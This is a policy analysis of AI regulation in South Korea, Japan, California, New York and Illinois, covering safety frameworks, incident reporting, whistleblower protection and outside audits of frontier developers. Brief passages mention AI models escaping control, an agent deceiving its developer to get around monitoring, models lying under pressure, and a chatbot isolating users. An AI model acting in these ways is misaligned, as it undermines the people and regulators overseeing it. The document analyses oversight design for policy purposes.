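The ministry opened a help desk and published guidelines on high-impact AI, companies' duties, impact assessments, labelling and the safety of advanced models. Companies still want more detail. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend the grace period beyond January 2027 because the transparency criteria were unclear and the notice on high-impact duties wasn't final (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다*). The same article cites a survey in which only 2% of 101 start-ups had a compliance plan and were preparing for the Act. That survey dates from around the time the law took effect, so it can't show whether the help desk has helped.

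South Korea's parliament has already amended the AI Basic Act once. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), most of the changes that needed detailed rules were due to take effect on 21 July. These changes encourage public bodies to buy AI products and widen the groups that count as vulnerable because they have trouble using AI, such as job seekers and farmers. The three new articles all concern support for industry and research.

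In November the National AI Strategy Committee decided to revise the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and security, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Compensation is one candidate for revision. At the seminar where Kang spoke, a researcher from the National Assembly's research service said the Act does too little to divide responsibility between developers and operators, or to help people harmed by an AI agent.

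### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, three months after the government introduced it, and the Act was fully in force by September. Before that, Japan relied on voluntary documents, such as the principles and business guidelines that Kyrychenko and colleagues included in their review. The Act largely keeps that voluntary approach but gives the government a legal basis for getting involved.

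Article 7 of Japan's AI Promotion Act requires businesses that develop or use AI products and services to cooperate with government measures. Article 13 requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to study how people use AI, analyse cases in which improper use has violated people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice or information. The Act doesn't mention publicly naming companies, but the government has described this as an option in serious cases. The prime minister leads a headquarters of all cabinet ministers that coordinates the work.

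Suppose Japanese families complain that the companion chatbot has isolated their relatives. Officials could ask the company how often users talk to it and what it does when someone seems dependent. They could then advise the company to add time limits, and publish what they learned if it refused. But the AI Promotion Act gives them no power to enter the company's offices, order a change or punish a false answer. They would have to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy or consumer protection.

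Publicity can seriously threaten a company that sells to Japanese hospitals or banks, since its customers can go elsewhere, but it has little effect on an anonymous website with no reputation to lose. It also works only if officials know the facts, and a company that expects criticism has the most reason to withhold them.

Japan's government adopted its guidelines and first national AI plan in December 2025. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexual images of real people, the Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards and sent it questions. X restricted Grok's image feature that month, but regulators in Europe and elsewhere were also pressing it, so the episode is weak evidence of what a Japanese request can achieve alone.

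### Whether light rules are enough

Supporters of light rules argue that governments can adopt them quickly, learn from using them and tighten them later. Japan passed its act in three months, which supports the claim about speed. South Korea's experience doesn't, because its first general AI bill dates from 2021, the year the European Commission proposed the AI Act, yet South Korea passed its law after the EU did.

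There is better evidence that light rules build administrative capacity. Korean officials now have a procedure for classifying systems, a channel for companies' questions and a legal right to see large developers' risk assessments. But they have had little practice in the hardest part of the job, proving a violation against a company that contests it. 심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* that Amazon's cloud business considers Korea's preference for guidance over punishment a useful example for other countries. Amazon would have to follow any stricter rules, so its praise is weak evidence that the law protects the public.

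Critics reply that without real penalties, compliance depends on goodwill. Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea* that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would make Korean AI less competitive. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, objects instead to the concentration of power and recommends that the ministries that understand medicine, finance and transport write and enforce the rules for their own fields.

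Goodwill has some value, because a large company has customers, investors and future contracts to protect, and few would openly defy a ministry's order. But it is less reliable when compliance is expensive and failure is hard to see. A developer could lose far more than 30 million won by delaying a release for a month to finish its safety tests, and would lose nothing by skipping them if nobody noticed.

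Other Korean laws have had more force than the AI Basic Act. In February 2025 the privacy regulator had new downloads of the DeepSeek app suspended. Lee (2026) notes that someone who makes a sexual deepfake to distribute it can face five years in prison and a fine of around 50 million won. That penalty is heavier than the Act's maximum for a company that ignores an order about its largest model.

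Start-ups mainly need clear instructions, so a higher fine wouldn't help them. The largest developers can afford lawyers and safety staff, so they have much less need for another year without fines. Lee recommends phasing in enforcement and raising the penalties. The government could start with the large-model duties and tie those fines to turnover while small companies keep their grace period. So far, the government has used its power to amend the Act mainly to promote the industry, so the critics have the stronger case. Its decision on whether to let the grace period end in January 2027 will be the first real test of whether it intends to tighten the rules.

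## California's and New York's safety disclosure laws

California and New York use the same compute threshold as South Korea, 10²⁶ FLOP, but they let companies decide much of what the rules contain. Each large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, which it is then legally required to follow. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

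### From a pledge to a law

Published safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023, when METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed it and the first company tried it. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

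Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to:

- assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds;
- decide in advance what to do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or release the model at all.

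The commitments also called for outsiders to be able to check whether a model had crossed a threshold, but they set no penalty for companies that broke them. The deadline for publishing a framework was the next summit, in France in February 2025. Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, both signed, but neither had published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

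### What SB 53 requires

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer has further duties if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Every covered developer |
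| Report critical safety incidents | Every covered developer |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every covered developer |
| Protect whistleblowers | Every covered developer |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Those above $500 million |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Those above $500 million |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Those above $500 million |
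| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | Those above $500 million |

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies the law covers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only three models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and CSIS concluded from this that the law would apply only to xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too few, because developers rarely publish their training compute and the law also covers companies that have only started training such a model.

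SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition excludes harm that builds up over many separate conversations, as with the companion chatbot.

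The safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets its thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It can put these in the model card, a technical document that many companies already publish. A hospital could read in the card whether the developer had tested if the model could help with biological weapons, but the law doesn't require anything about the accuracy of the model's medical advice. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

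SB 53 also covers models that nobody outside the company can use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are confidential. Because the requirement applies to "any" assessment, a developer that carries out few will have little to send.

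### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury, whereas the EU's Code requires a report within five days. An agent that broke into another company's network and caused $10 million of damage might not count either, unless it had deceived its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Late changes to the bill limited some categories to cases of actual harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.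 This makes the reports less useful as an early warning, because a near miss is often the least harmful way to learn about a danger.

Whistleblowers may fill part of that gap. SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers can't use contracts to stop these employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and can't punish them for doing so. The law doesn't list journalists among the recipients of protected reports.

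In court, the employee only has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also send anonymous whistleblowers monthly updates on the investigation and inform their directors every quarter, except any director accused in the report.

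An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Company culture may matter as much as either law. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute examined, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. The institute's reviewers thought the terms of Meta's policy were reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

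A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, hides an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million. Smaller developers have duties under the law, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

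Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53. Proving that a developer violated its safety framework would require evidence from inside the company, but the law itself gives officials no power to inspect a developer or test its models. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

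### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten law, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies California's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its duties. The two laws differ mainly in these respects:

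| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | "Describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or as the developer chooses | Every three months, or as the state agrees |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
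| Statement to the state before operating | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, so the developer can't wait until it finishes investigating to report. Most companies covered by both laws will presumably follow New York's shorter deadline, so California may also receive reports sooner.

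The statement that developers file with New York names their main owners and their contacts for officials. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, making it easier to see who is covered. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. That is a negligible amount for a company with $500 million in revenue.

The most important difference between the two laws may be who administers them. New York gives the job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, and developers pay the office's costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's power to make rules as broad. The office can consider requiring developers to report or publish more, for example about what happened after an incident.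 California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to add to developers' duties.

### What lawmakers removed

Both laws are much weaker than the bills that came before them. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, including copies under their control. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

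| Measure | Where it appeared | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | SB 1047 | Nothing |
| Compulsory outside checks | SB 53 from July 2025; the first version of RAISE | Developers disclose how far they used outsiders |
| Bar on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | An earlier version of RAISE | Nothing |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047; SB 53; the first version of RAISE | SB 53 only |
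| Penalties of up to $10 million | SB 53 | $1 million in California |

According to another California State Assembly analysis, an intermediate version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down and when a model had exceeded one of their thresholds. The final law does not explicitly require either disclosure, although a summary of test results might reveal that a model had exceeded a threshold.

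Newsom argued in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security, because it focused on the largest models when small, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The argument was reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because that law has the same compute threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue.

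Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This was a fair criticism of the bar on release, because a developer could hardly know in advance what a court would consider an unreasonable risk and might have withheld a useful model out of caution. But lawmakers could have answered the objection by defining the risk more precisely. Instead they removed the bar, and the final law leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

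CSIS attributes most of the removals to industry opposition. The shutdown requirement would also have been little use for open-weight models. The removal of whistleblower protection is harder to explain, because the protection costs companies little and California kept it.

### The trouble with self-written rules

Suppose two developers test whether their models can break into company networks. The first has promised in its framework to "apply appropriate safeguards to models with significant hacking abilities". The second has promised not to release any model that breaks into more than two of its 20 test networks. Both models break into 12 networks, and both developers release them.

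A developer that clearly breaks a specific promise in its framework faces a penalty. One that promised only "appropriate" safeguards can argue that its safeguards were appropriate, and an official would have trouble proving otherwise. The law therefore exposes a company to more risk when it makes a clearer promise, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording next time.

Some commitments in published frameworks are easier to enforce than others. Anthropic once promised to pause development unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework replaced this with a commitment to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. The attorney general would struggle to prove that a company had failed to consider a pause.

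By contrast, the framework xAI published in August 2025 set a numerical limit, requiring a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. An outsider with access to a model can run such a test and check whether the model meets the limit. But the limit is far too loose, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

A developer can also change its framework, but both laws require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Neither law requires the justification to be a good one. Within that deadline, a developer could relax a limit, release a model that exceeds the old limit the next day, and publish the new framework almost a month later. Until then, a careful reader might be able to infer the change from the report that accompanies the release, but other readers would miss it.

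Officials can also act under the ban on false statements. A company that publishes a claim of thorough testing it never did has broken the law, however vague its framework is. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects honest mistakes but also gives companies a possible defense in court.

New York's phrase "in detail" could be the best remedy in either law. If the state's new office rejected "appropriate safeguards" as a detailed description, the first developer would have to write something an official could check. The office could also issue rules on how much detail is enough. The law isn't in force yet, so the office has done neither.

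### How outside experts rate the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, publishes the most detailed recent ratings. For its July 2026 edition, it gathered public documents and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall grade.

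| Company | Overall | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. The experts judged how well each company identified risks, turned them into measurable thresholds, reduced them, and assigned responsibility for decisions. They found that thresholds were rarely numerical. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's safety advisers, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of top executives.

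The same four leading companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause if a model approached a dangerous limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was breaking down before governments had built a lasting replacement. The companies usually cited competition. A developer that stops alone may lose customers to a rival with fewer safeguards, so the retreat is understandable, but it leaves little of the most demanding promise in the Seoul commitments.

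These grades measure documents and public evidence more than actual safety. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and four of the nine didn't answer its survey. The experts also set their own weights for the indicators. One indicator outside the framework category gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy position and still run careful tests.

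SaferAI scores the frameworks as a percentage. CSIS reports that in ratings from before SaferAI's July 2026 update, the best company scored 34%, and SaferAI described risk management at every company as weak or very weak. The Future of Life Institute agrees with SaferAI, but their assessments are not fully independent, because the Institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied much of the evidence.

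SB 53 took effect between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, so they offer a rough before-and-after comparison. The earlier edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December, had already criticized missing thresholds and a lack of independent oversight. The top overall grade was a C+ in both editions. The leading companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The laws may therefore have lengthened the documents without making the commitments much firmer, though five months is a short time in which to expect more.

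### The case for starting with disclosure

Supporters of disclosure can point out that without the documents, nobody could have made these criticisms or noticed that a promise had disappeared. SB 53 also stops large developers from taking their frameworks down, as they could under a voluntary system.

Disclosure also places little burden on companies. Most of those affected already had frameworks and model cards, and the revenue threshold exempts start-ups from the heavier duties. In Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, Newsom defended SB 53 as a way to protect communities while letting the industry thrive. The EU's Code requires companies to run far more tests and write far longer reports.

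The main objection is that disclosure doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of the model's hacking ability, and CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled the company to do this. A rival with a similar model could publish its test results, describe the danger accurately, release the model the same day and still comply with SB 53, as long as its framework allowed the release.

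Disclosure laws are therefore worth having mainly if governments add to them. Both laws partly provide for this. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's new office can write rules without waiting for the legislature. A federal law could still override both state laws.

CSIS suspects that SB 53 created a "lock-in effect", because after California settled on a modest law, New York rewrote its stronger one to match and a Massachusetts bill moved in the same direction. Illinois's law has much the same structure as California's, but it goes further by restoring the compulsory outside checks that California and New York had removed.

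## Illinois's compulsory outside audits

California's attorney general would need evidence from inside a developer to prove that it broke its own safety framework. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to look for that evidence. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It was the third state law of its kind and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

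### What the Act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. It requires audits only for developers that exceed both 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and $500 million in yearly revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among these developers.

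The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days to comply. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and make no false statements about any of this. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them.

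The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must explain any material departure from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also describe the auditor's methods and list the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

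Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. Officials who ask for access also get a redacted version, so enforcers may see no more than the public does. The developer must keep the full text for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward, so a court could presumably order the company to produce it.

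The Act's two main rules on auditor independence are that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a moderate audit could cost more than the largest fine for a first skipped audit. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

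A bad report doesn't bring a fine by itself, but it could give Illinois's attorney general the evidence for one. The audit may also make California's law easier to enforce, because California's attorney general can read the published version and most large developers will presumably use the same framework in both states.

### Supporters, critics and the courts

The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Pritzker said that Congress should have passed something similar but that many of its members were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. Mary Edly-Allen, the senator behind the bill, said it aimed to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats.

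Critics said the law would harm innovation and pick winners (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*). The cost of an audit gives this objection little support. Based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a limited audit would cost a company just above the revenue threshold about 0.06% to 0.12% of its annual revenue, plus staff time. Companies below the threshold don't need an audit.

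The law firm Akerman expects constitutional challenges, although it thinks lawmakers designed the Act to avoid them by relying on disclosure and private auditors. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado over its AI law, and Jenner & Block warns in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department may challenge other states' laws too. No one is known to have sued over the Illinois Act by early December 2026.

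The Act lets developers comply by following a federal law or guidance document, but only if it requires equivalent outside audits. Congress could still override the Act altogether.

### What an audit could establish

A headline that a company "passed its safety audit" could mean that the company kept its promises, that the promises were good enough, or that its model is safe. An auditor needs different access to support each claim.

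| Question | What the auditor needs | Does the Act require an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company follow its framework? | The unredacted framework, dated test records, release decisions, staff interviews | Yes |
| Is the framework adequate? | The reasoning behind each limit, specialists in each risk, an outside standard for comparison | No, though the auditor must assess internal controls |
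| Is the model safe? | The model with and without its safeguards, the ability to retrain it, data on how people use it | No |

The Act's wording on access mentions "materials" but not models. An auditor could argue that running a model is reasonably necessary to check what the company has said about it, but a reluctant developer could reply that the records are enough. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, outside evaluators test the model, not the company's conduct.

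Suppose a developer's framework contains the sentence "We test every new model for biological risk before release." To verify it, an auditor could gather the following evidence.

| Evidence | What the auditor checks | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| List of every model released that year, compared with deployment and billing records | Whether the list is complete | A version for one customer that nobody tested |
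| Test plan, with its date | Whether staff chose the tests and the pass mark before seeing results | A pass mark lowered afterwards |
| Raw test logs | Which version staff tested, when, and how many times | Bad runs left out of the summary |
| Release approval | Whether the person who approved the launch had the results | A test that finished after the launch |
| Separate interviews with a tester, a biologist and a product manager | Whether their accounts agree with one another and with the records | Pressure to finish early or narrow the tests |
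| Rerun of a sample of the tests | Whether the auditor gets similar scores | Errors or invented results |
| Comparison of the tested model with the one customers use | Whether they behave alike | A change made after testing |

Interviews matter because records seldom show when employees are under pressure. Brundage and colleagues describe internal surveys at Boeing, where some employees certified aircraft parts on behalf of the American aviation regulator. Of these employees, 39% felt "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern.

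An auditor usually has time to check only a sample, which limits what a clean report proves. Imagine that the developer released 40 versions of its models in a year and skipped the biological tests for four of them. If the auditor picks ten versions at random, the chance of missing all four is:

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

The auditor would therefore have a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong. Checking 20 versions would cut this to about 5%. Both figures assume that the developer's list is complete, and a company that wanted to hide an untested model would leave it off. The first row of the table is therefore very important, because an auditor who gets the list only from the safety team is relying on the people being audited.

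Even if the auditor found all four, it isn't clear what they would report. The Act doesn't define "substantially complied", so one auditor might accept 36 tests out of 40 and another might not. The attorney general wouldn't have to accept the more generous view, because the penalty for breaking a framework applies to any failure to comply, substantial or not.

The promise itself is also weak. A developer could keep it by giving each model ten multiple-choice biology questions the night before launch, and the auditor would have to report that the company had followed its framework. A biologist could see at once that the test was inadequate. Someone would have to spend weeks trying to get useful help with a pathogen from the model to find out whether it was dangerous. The word "release" leaves another gap, because a model that only the company's own staff use might never need the test.

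Brundage and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company and readers apply the result to the whole. A company can run a secure public website, for instance, and still store its model weights on a poorly protected server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its computing hardware.

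### How much confidence the audit gives

The Act doesn't specify how deep an audit must go. Brundage and colleagues recommend at least their limited level for all frontier developers and the moderate level for the most advanced ones. The Illinois audit fits neither level well. An auditor could do much of a moderate audit by spending months reading decision records and interviewing staff, but without running the model, the audit would fall short of even the limited level, which includes tests for dangerous abilities.

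Only a few audits of this kind exist. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first at the limited level. In January 2026 they expected moderate audits to be feasible by mid-year. They thought the high level might be possible by early 2027 and the very high level by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Several of them work for organisations that could carry out such audits and could benefit from demand for them, though they openly acknowledge what the cheaper audits miss.

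Illinois can expect its first auditors to catch sloppy work but not deliberate deception. For instance, an auditor would need detailed records of how a company used its chips to detect an undisclosed training run, and the Act doesn't require developers to keep such records.

A yearly audit is much better suited to things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, than to filters and connected tools. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the company makes a material change. In Illinois, a favourable report could stay on the company's website until the next one, with nothing to warn readers that the product had changed.

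### Other designs

States and private bodies have proposed other ways to organise outside checks. These proposals differ mainly in what the checker examines and who decides whether the checker is competent.

| Design | What the checker examines | Who vets the checker | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Whether a developer follows its framework and related duties | The developer, under conditions in the Act | Compulsory from 2028 |
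| Connecticut's verification organisations | Whether AI systems meet safety standards | The state's consumer protection department | Pilot programme |
| Virginia's verification organisations | Whether models or applications meet standards for preventing injury and damage | Possibly a state agency | Feasibility study |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation manages AI | Accreditation bodies | Voluntary and available |
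| Graded audits | The whole company, at a stated level of confidence | A proposed oversight body | Proposal, with early trials |

An independent verification organisation is a private body, approved by the state, that checks AI systems against safety standards. Virginia's original bill would have had a state agency license such bodies with help from an advisory board, according to a summary by the Virginia Public Access Project (2026). Lawmakers reduced this to a study. The act (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) orders a legislative commission to assess whether the idea is feasible, and to consider licensing only if it recommends going ahead. The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026. Fathom (2026), which welcomed the act, said lawmakers approved the study by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other.

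Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations for a pilot that a research institute will evaluate, according to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

The strength of this design is that the state checks the auditors, which Illinois doesn't do. It could also reach products that the Illinois Act doesn't cover. A companion chatbot is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but if it encouraged a user to harm himself, that would be a personal injury of the kind Virginia's study covers. The weakness is that someone still has to write the standards, and Virginia's commission has to consider whether measurable ones exist.

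ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is the most practical option today. It sets out how an organisation should manage AI, with policies, clear responsibilities, risk assessments and regular internal reviews. An outside certifier checks that the organisation has such a system and uses it. Companies of any size can apply, including those that only use AI. But each organisation largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard does not limit what a model may be able to do. A hospital can learn from a supplier's certificate that the supplier has a process for assessing risk, which is useful, but it learns little about a particular model. The hospital should also ask which products the certificate covers.

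These designs could work together. A certificate could reduce an auditor's routine work on a company's procedures, leaving more time for the tests and release decisions that matter most, but it would be a poor substitute for the audit.

### Finding auditors and paying them

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of the most capable models, including staff at government institutes that test models. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI, has 15 to 20. If every leading developer wanted the deepest audits at once, there wouldn't be enough people to do them.

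Illinois needs far fewer auditors. If five developers each needed ten auditors for three months, the audits would take 12.5 person-years. Brundage and colleagues think broad coverage at the lower levels is achievable, partly by training academic researchers. Specialists are scarcer, especially as many AI experts own shares in the companies they would examine. The Act lets an audit firm qualify by contracting with experts, so a large accounting firm could hire a few biologists and hackers. But no agency is responsible for checking a firm's competence, so a firm could also hire one weak consultant and claim to be competent.

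A more serious problem is that the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again the next year. The ban on paying for a good result doesn't remove the pressure to please the developer, because the developer can decline to rehire an auditor without recording why.

Financial auditing shows the danger of letting auditors sell other services to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues recount that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking arrangements it had helped design, and a harsh audit would have put more than half its income from Enron at risk. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients.

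The Illinois Act doesn't explicitly bar a firm from both advising and auditing the same developer. A firm could help a developer write its safety framework in spring and audit the developer's compliance in autumn. An official might argue that a large consulting contract is a forbidden "financial interest", but the Act doesn't define the term. Banning firms from selling both services to the same developer would cost little and is the most obvious amendment to make before 2028.

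Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry could pay for audits. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk, but some are trying to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. There is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements work.

### Standards and secrets

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards, but nobody has written an equally detailed and widely accepted set for frontier AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as access, independence and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. AEF-1 would help readers judge whether an auditor was free to do the work properly, but it wouldn't set how dangerous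 a model has to be before the company should withhold it.

Without an outside standard, an auditor has to check the company against its own framework, and can do little if that framework is vague. Audits could add to the incentive for vague wording that California's law already creates, since a company with an outside auditor is more likely to be caught breaking a clear promise. An honest auditor could counter this by listing the promises that were too vague to verify. The Act doesn't require such a list, but it doesn't prohibit one either.

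Developers reasonably worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or information that could help an attacker. At least two leading AI companies have already had research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues, though not by auditors. The Act lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. Companies preparing for a merger use similar precautions, such as sealed rooms and separate teams.

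Strict precautions, however, make audits harder. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare records from different months, and a second auditor will struggle to check the first one's work. Technology may eventually help. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets both sides protect their information during a test, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

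Redactions also need an outside check, because the developer decides what to remove from the report before officials see it. The Act allows redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and the developer must justify each one as far as it safely can. Officials can't easily judge those justifications without seeing the missing text, but the auditor can because it wrote the report. METR has done something similar by reading an unredacted Anthropic document and commenting publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Illinois could require every auditor to do the same.

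### Liability

A developer with far more money could sue an auditor who publishes a damaging finding in good faith, and even a weak case would be expensive to defend. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need examination. A company can also suspend independent researchers' accounts or threaten them with legal action if their tests break its terms of use.

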